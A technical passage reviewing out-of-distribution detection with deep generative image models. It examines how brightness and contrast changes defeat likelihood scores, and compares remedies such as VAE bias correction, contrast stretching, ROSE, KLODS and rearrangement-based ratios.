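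| Choi and colleagues | VAE trained on CIFAR-10 | Brightness, 0.2 to 1.8 | Fixed steps of 0.2 | Ratio with four background models | Normal brightness only: 0.428 on CelebA, 0.081 on SVHN |

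## Ways to reduce dependence on input scale

Changes in contrast or brightness can hide an out-of-distribution image from a typicality test and from likelihood ratios that use some background models. Researchers have tried to prevent this by standardizing the image before scoring it, correcting the likelihood, or replacing the likelihood with another quantity from the same model. A successful remedy may keep the score the same when the contrast changes, or it may let the score change but still flag out-of-distribution images. Only the first kind keeps in-distribution images taken in dim light or fog from being wrongly flagged.

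### Correcting the likelihood of a VAE

Chauhan, U and colleagues, in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (2022), found that a VAE's likelihood depends on pixel values even when the reconstruction is perfect. Their main decoder uses the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which covers values between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

$$\log p(x \mid z) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big[\log C(\lambda_i) + x_i \log \lambda_i + (1 - x_i)\log(1 - \lambda_i)\big].$$

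The decoder outputs $\lambda_i$ for pixel $i$, and $C(\lambda_i)$ makes the density integrate to one. Suppose the decoder sets every $\lambda_i$ so that the expected value equals the actual pixel value. A mid-grey pixel then contributes 0 nats to the log-likelihood, because the distribution that fits it is flat. A pixel at 0.1 or 0.9 contributes 1.30 nats, because its distribution is concentrated near one end of the range. Over a 32×32 greyscale image, a uniform dark grey of 0.1 therefore has a log-likelihood 1,334 nats higher than a uniform mid-grey, though the reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

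The correction subtracts this advantage:

$$\log p_c(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{cB}}(x; \lambda^*),$$

where $p_{\text{cB}}$ is the continuous Bernoulli density and $\lambda^*$ holds the values that would reproduce the image exactly. The subtracted term plays the part of a reference model, although it is not a proper density. It depends on which pixel values occur and not on how they are arranged, so it can remove an effect of brightness without removing any information about shapes.

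A categorical decoder, which gives each of the 256 pixel levels its own probability, also needs this correction in practice, although in theory it should not. This is because the trained decoder is more certain about pixels near black and white than about greys. For each pixel level and colour channel, Chauhan and colleagues measure the average probability that the decoder gives to the correct level over the training images. For a test image, they look up the corresponding corrections and subtract them. Neither version requires retraining the VAE.

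Contrast is harder to correct this way. For the same kind of model and the same images, higher contrast gave higher likelihoods with the continuous Bernoulli decoder but a worse reconstruction term with the categorical decoder. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the output distribution.

### Contrast normalization

To deal with contrast, Chauhan and colleagues change the image itself. Their contrast stretching replaces each pixel value by

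$$x'_i = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(0, \frac{x_i - P_5}{P_{95} - P_5}\right), 1\right),$$

where $P_5$ and $P_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all values in that image. A contrast change with factor $a$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $a$, so it has no effect on the result. A brightness change cancels too. Both statements hold only if nothing has been clipped or rounded, and the image must have some spread to begin with, since a constant image would require dividing by zero.

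Two four-pixel images illustrate the benefit and the drawback. The first is an in-distribution photograph, and the second is an out-of-distribution image with very little contrast. Because each image has so few pixels, its lowest and highest values replace the percentiles.

| Image | Pixel values | Variance | After stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60, 100, 140, 180 | 2,000 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
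| Familiar, contrast halved | 90, 110, 130, 150 | 500 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
| Foreign | 110, 114, 118, 122 | 20 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |

After stretching, halving the contrast of the familiar image no longer makes any difference, but the foreign image has become identical to the familiar one. If no training photograph has a variance near 20, the raw foreign image was easy to flag, but no detector that sees only the stretched version can flag it. The method relies on real images usually differing in pattern as well as variance.

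One could keep the discarded information by recording the contrast separately and setting a second cutoff for it. Whether to do this depends on the application. Unusual contrast is probably a nuisance for a camera that works in all weathers, but in a medical scanner it may mean that the machine is faulty.

With a VAE trained on CelebA, the uncorrected likelihood had AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.79 on four other photograph datasets. Bias correction with contrast stretching raised them to between 0.85 and 0.88. The corrected score separated FashionMNIST from MNIST perfectly. The ablations suggest that stretching matters most for natural images, and that applying it only at test time still improves detection. Histogram equalization, which spreads an image's pixel values evenly over the range, worked about as well as stretching. Training the VAE on images with varied brightness and contrast helped less.

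That last result is a little surprising, since training on varied contrast is the standard way to make a classifier tolerate it. A density model trained this way has to spread its probability over all the variants, but the training doesn't require it to assign the same likelihood to a dark copy as to a bright one. Stretching removes the difference between the copies before they reach the model.

The method did poorly with CIFAR-10 as the training set. Chauhan and colleagues think this is because a VAE has to reproduce an image pixel by pixel, so it learns where things are in the frame. Faces in CelebA are always in the same place, while animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are not. If they are right, the method suits centred portraits or brain scans better than ordinary photographs, and contrast was not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. Scoring takes one forward pass and was up to 100 times faster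 than with the competing methods.

### Comparing an image with its own rearrangement

*Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) starts from a weakness of compressors as references. When a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 scored single-colour images, the log-likelihood ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour, but PNG compressed all the images to nearly the same length. Subtracting nearly equal lengths cannot cancel this variation, so the input-complexity score of a plain area must still depend on its brightness.

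Their alternative uses the same model twice:

$$\log p(x) - \log p(x'),$$

where $x'$ is a rearranged copy of $x$. A low value means OOD. "Stirring" rotates and mirrors the image in seven ways, and "shaking" swaps its halves or quarters in nine ways. The final score adds up the differences. Each rearrangement leaves most neighbouring pixels together but moves larger structures to unfamiliar places. An upside-down face should lose a lot of likelihood under a model trained on faces, while an upside-down traffic sign should lose little, since the model has learned nothing about which way up traffic signs go.

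The score is a likelihood ratio between $p(x)$ and $p(x')$, where $x'$ is a copy of $x$ with its pixels rearranged. Rearranging pixels preserves volume, so $r(x) = p(x')$ is a proper density, and no second model is needed. The copy also has exactly the same pixel values as the original, so if the model treated all pixels as independent with one common distribution, the two terms would be equal at any contrast and the score would be zero.

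Real models have learned some arrangement, and then contrast still matters. Suppose $p$ is a zero-mean Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and $P$ is the matrix that rearranges the pixels. The score is

$$\log p(x) - \log p(Px) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, x^{\top}\big(\Sigma^{-1} - P^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}P\big)\,x.$$

If the image's mean is zero, scaling its contrast by a factor $a$ multiplies this log-likelihood ratio by $a^2$. The sign never changes, which is an improvement on the ratio between a narrow and a broad Gaussian, but the size does. A familiar photograph that scores 100 nats falls to 25 at half contrast, and a foreign one that scores 10 rises to 40 at double contrast, so the foreign one would score as more familiar. For photographs the dependence is probably weaker than $a^2$, because PixelCNN++ adjusts its predictive uncertainty based on the preceding pixels.

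Stirring reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on unaltered CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Umapathi and colleagues also tested the ratio to a background model, using a simpler PixelCNN++ than Ren and colleagues did. They found that the ratio did much worse than in the original paper and conclude that its success depends on the architecture. Stirring beat the ratio by about 80% on average on natural images.

The method still depends partly on the plain likelihood. It immediately classifies an image as OOD if its log-likelihood is more than three median absolute deviations below the training median, because the difference between two very low log-likelihoods is noisy. A photograph with enough added contrast could fall below that threshold whatever it shows. For VAEs, the researchers first had to apply contrast stretching and the bias correction described above, because rearranging the image did not remove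 those biases by itself.

Scoring an image takes 14 milliseconds with stirring and 18 with shaking, compared with about 5 for the input-complexity score and 8 for a background-model ratio. The background model also has to be trained first.

### ROSE

Choi and colleagues proposed their own score, ROSE ("robust out-of-distribution detection score"), alongside their brightness experiments. It estimates how much a trained model would have to change if the test image were added to its training data. A familiar image should require almost no change.

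Actually retraining for each image would be far too slow, so ROSE approximates the answer from the gradient at the current parameters $\theta_0$:

$$S(x) = s(x)^{\top} F^{-1} s(x), \qquad s(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p(x \mid \theta_0).$$

The vector $s(x)$ is the gradient of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. The Fisher information matrix $F$ is the average of $s\,s^{\top}$ over ID images, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which ID images also have large gradients. A network has millions of parameters, so the full matrix would not fit in memory. Choi and colleagues approximate it layer by layer, standardize each layer's score using its mean and spread on ID images, and take the largest standardized score.

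ROSE was far more robust than the likelihood ratios to changes in the brightness of the out-of-distribution images. The table gives ROSE's AUROCs for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

| Brightness factor b | CelebA | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.954 | 0.809 |
| 0.4 | 0.890 | 0.807 |
| 0.6 | 0.818 | 0.861 |
| 0.8 | 0.774 | 0.893 |
| 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.907 |
| 1.2 | 0.871 | 0.920 |
| 1.4 | 0.928 | 0.934 |
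| 1.6 | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| 1.8 | 0.976 | 0.965 |

On faces, ROSE's AUROC never fell below 0.774 and averaged 0.883, compared with at most 0.519 for the four ratios. On house numbers, its mean of 0.894 was slightly below the 0.901 of the ratio with DCT blur, and random network distillation did better than ROSE with three of its four perturbations, reaching a mean of up to 0.971. But those methods do well only when the perturbation suits the dataset, and ROSE doesn't require choosing one.

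The AUROC for faces is lowest near normal brightness and rises on both sides. So ROSE does respond to brightness, and quite strongly. It just responds in a direction that helps, because both dark and bright images look unusual to it. The Gaussian example behaves the same way. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the variance of the pixel values, which it has learned to be 1. For an image with $D$ values whose mean square is $s$, the gradient is $D(s-1)/2$ and the Fisher information is $D/2$, so

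$$S(x) = \frac{D}{2}(s - 1)^2.$$

This score is zero at $s = 1$ and grows as $s$ moves away from 1 in either direction. ID images score 1 on average. With $D = 3{,}072$, cutting the contrast of an average ID image by only 5% raises its score to 14.6. ROSE would flag this ID image but miss the OOD image with $s = 4$ if its contrast were halved, because its score would then be zero. In this one-parameter case, ROSE is equivalent to a typicality test.

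Adding parameters to the model lets the score detect some images it would otherwise miss. If the model also learns the mean, the score gains a term $Dm^2$, where $m$ is the image's mean, so it can detect an image with the right mean square but the wrong average brightness. A deep network has parameters for edges, textures and larger patterns, each of which can reveal a different mismatch. That would explain why faces at normal brightness are still detectable. The extra parameters don't eliminate false alarms, though, and Choi and colleagues left the brightness of the CIFAR-10 photographs unchanged.

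ROSE scored about 110 images per second on one graphics card, compared with about 2.5 for likelihood regret. It needs ID images to estimate $F$, but it performed well even with very few. Its weak results were on unaltered data, such as CIFAR-10 against LSUN scenes (0.526 with the VAE) and FashionMNIST against MNIST (0.562 with Glow). The brightness results in the table are for the VAE and might differ for Glow.

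### Gradient norms in separate layers

A later method, from *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), also uses gradients with respect to the parameters. It computes one number per layer,

$$f_j(x) = \big\| \nabla_{\theta_j} \log p(x) \big\|^2,$$

where $\theta_j$ are the parameters of layer $j$. In a Glow with 1,353 layers, these numbers differed by orders of magnitude between layers, so a single norm over the whole network would mostly reflect a few of them. They were also only weakly correlated. The method therefore estimates the joint density of the layer norms and flags an image whose combination is improbable. It beat the typicality test for most of the models and dataset pairs in the experiments, and it also works with diffusion models.

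The paper proves that these gradients do not depend on how the images are encoded. Converting an image to another colour format adds a Jacobian term to $\log p(x)$, but that term does not contain $\theta$, so differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes it. For twenty CIFAR-10 images, converting from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value changed the likelihood itself by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, compared with a gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the original Glow experiment.

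An exact likelihood ratio also has this invariance. But the paper points out that a background model can lose it, because replacement pixels drawn uniformly from 0 to 255 in one colour format are not uniform in another.

As with the exact ratio, this invariance does not protect against a change in contrast. In the Gaussian example, the gradient $D(s-1)/2$ changes with the image's contrast. The theorem therefore does not guarantee robustness to image processing.

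### KLODS

Zhang and colleagues showed that adjusting contrast defeats the typicality test, then designed KLODS, a score based on the distribution of the latent codes instead of the likelihood. A flow turns ID images into codes that closely follow a standard Gaussian. Since the mapping is invertible, it preserves the divergence between two distributions, so OOD images that differ greatly from the training images should have codes that differ greatly from that Gaussian. This can be true even when the two sets of images have the same likelihoods.

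The procedure for a group of images is:

1. Encode each image with Glow, which gives a 4×4 grid with 48 channels.
2. Treat each channel as a separate vector of 16 numbers, so that one image supplies 48 vectors.
3. Pool the vectors from the whole group and compute their mean $\tilde\mu$ and covariance $\tilde\Sigma$.
4. Flag the group if the divergence of this fitted Gaussian from the standard one is high:

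$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\{-\log|\tilde\Sigma| + \operatorname{Tr}(\tilde\Sigma) + \tilde\mu^{\top}\tilde\mu - n\big\},$$

where $n = 16$ is the length of the vectors.

The determinant is what makes the difference. Take just two code values with mean zero, the same variance $s$ and correlation $\rho$. The formula becomes

$$(s - \log s - 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - \rho^2).$$

The first part is zero at $s = 1$ and positive elsewhere, much like a typicality test. The second part depends only on the correlation $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.8$ it is 0.51, so the total is at least 0.51 for any $s$. If the flow were linear, a contrast change would alter only $s$, so an adversary could hide the scale of the codes but not their correlation. Glow is not linear, so the correlation may change somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found stronger correlations in the codes of out-of-distribution images in all their experiments,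 especially between neighbouring positions, which is why they keep whole channels together.

The table gives AUROCs for groups of five images.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Contrast factor a | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.08 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 0.07 | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
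| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3 | 0.992 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.3 | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the greyed CIFAR-10 photographs in the first row, the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.316 and KLODS reached 0.970, the clearest success against deliberate contrast changes. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, however, lowering the contrast of ImageNet32 still reduced KLODS's AUROC by 18 points, and testing images in groups of ten recovered only two of those points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on CIFAR-10 to the model, since this Glow does not generate convincing CIFAR-10 images and its codes may be further from the standard Gaussian.

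KLODS detects notMNIST perfectly at contrast 0.005, but the letters have almost vanished at that contrast, and KLODS also detects completely flat images perfectly. It may be flagging flatness rather than letters, in which case it would also flag low-contrast images of clothes.

With a single image, the method must estimate 136 variances and covariances from only 48 vectors, compared with 240 vectors for a group of five images. When the contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs was reduced, its single-image AUROC under the SVHN model reportedly fell from 0.989 to 0.725, slightly below the 0.753 that the input-complexity score reached on the same altered images. The robustness shown in the table therefore seems to depend on having several images from the same source.

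KLODS needs no second model and adds little computation after encoding. VAEs are harder because their encoders are not invertible, so the guarantee about divergences does not apply. Their codes were also too short to split, so Zhang and colleagues used the unsplit version. It reached AUROCs of at least 0.988 on almost all pairs, but with groups of 25 inputs.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

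Kim and Yoon's 2026 method keeps the likelihood of a flow but alters the test image before scoring it. It builds on their finding that adding faint noise only to the house-number images makes them easy to detect. Noise raises the entropy of the inputs, which removes the advantage of simple images.

A detector does not know in advance which images are OOD, so it cannot add noise only to those. Kim and Yoon instead compare each test image with a memory bank of ID examples and perturb it more strongly the less it resembles them semantically. Unfamiliar images lose most of their likelihood as a result, while familiar ones keep nearly all of it. The flow needs no further training.

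A drawback is the memory bank, which has to represent the ID data well and be searched for every input. The method also depends heavily on the similarity measure. If a photograph of a dog in fog is rated as similar to the ID dogs, it receives little noise, and its score then depends on how the flow responds to low contrast. If it is rated as dissimilar, the method creates a false alarm that the flow alone might have avoided. If similarity separates ID from OOD inputs well by itself, thresholding it directly would be simpler. Comparing the method with that simpler detector on images whose contrast has been changed would show how much the flow contributes.

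### Detectors based on diffusion models

Umapathi and colleagues noted in 2022 that diffusion models were hard to use for OOD detection because computing their likelihoods requires special approximations. More recent detectors, including EigenScore (2025) and DUO (2026), still use diffusion models. However, the likelihoods from diffusion models are not a safe alternative, since *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* found the same reversed rankings in them.

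Scores that do not use the likelihood can also depend on input scale. Suppose the training data follow $N(0,1)$ and a denoiser has learned to remove noise of variance 1, so its best estimate of the clean value is half the noisy value. For test data with mean square $s$, the average squared error is $(s+1)/4$, which is 0.5 for data from the training distribution but only 0.31 for data at half contrast. A detector that flags large denoising errors would therefore accept the low-contrast data, for the same reason that a likelihood threshold does. The uncertainty of the estimate is the same for every input in this example, so a score based on it would not depend on contrast, but it also could not use contrast as evidence that an input is out of distribution.
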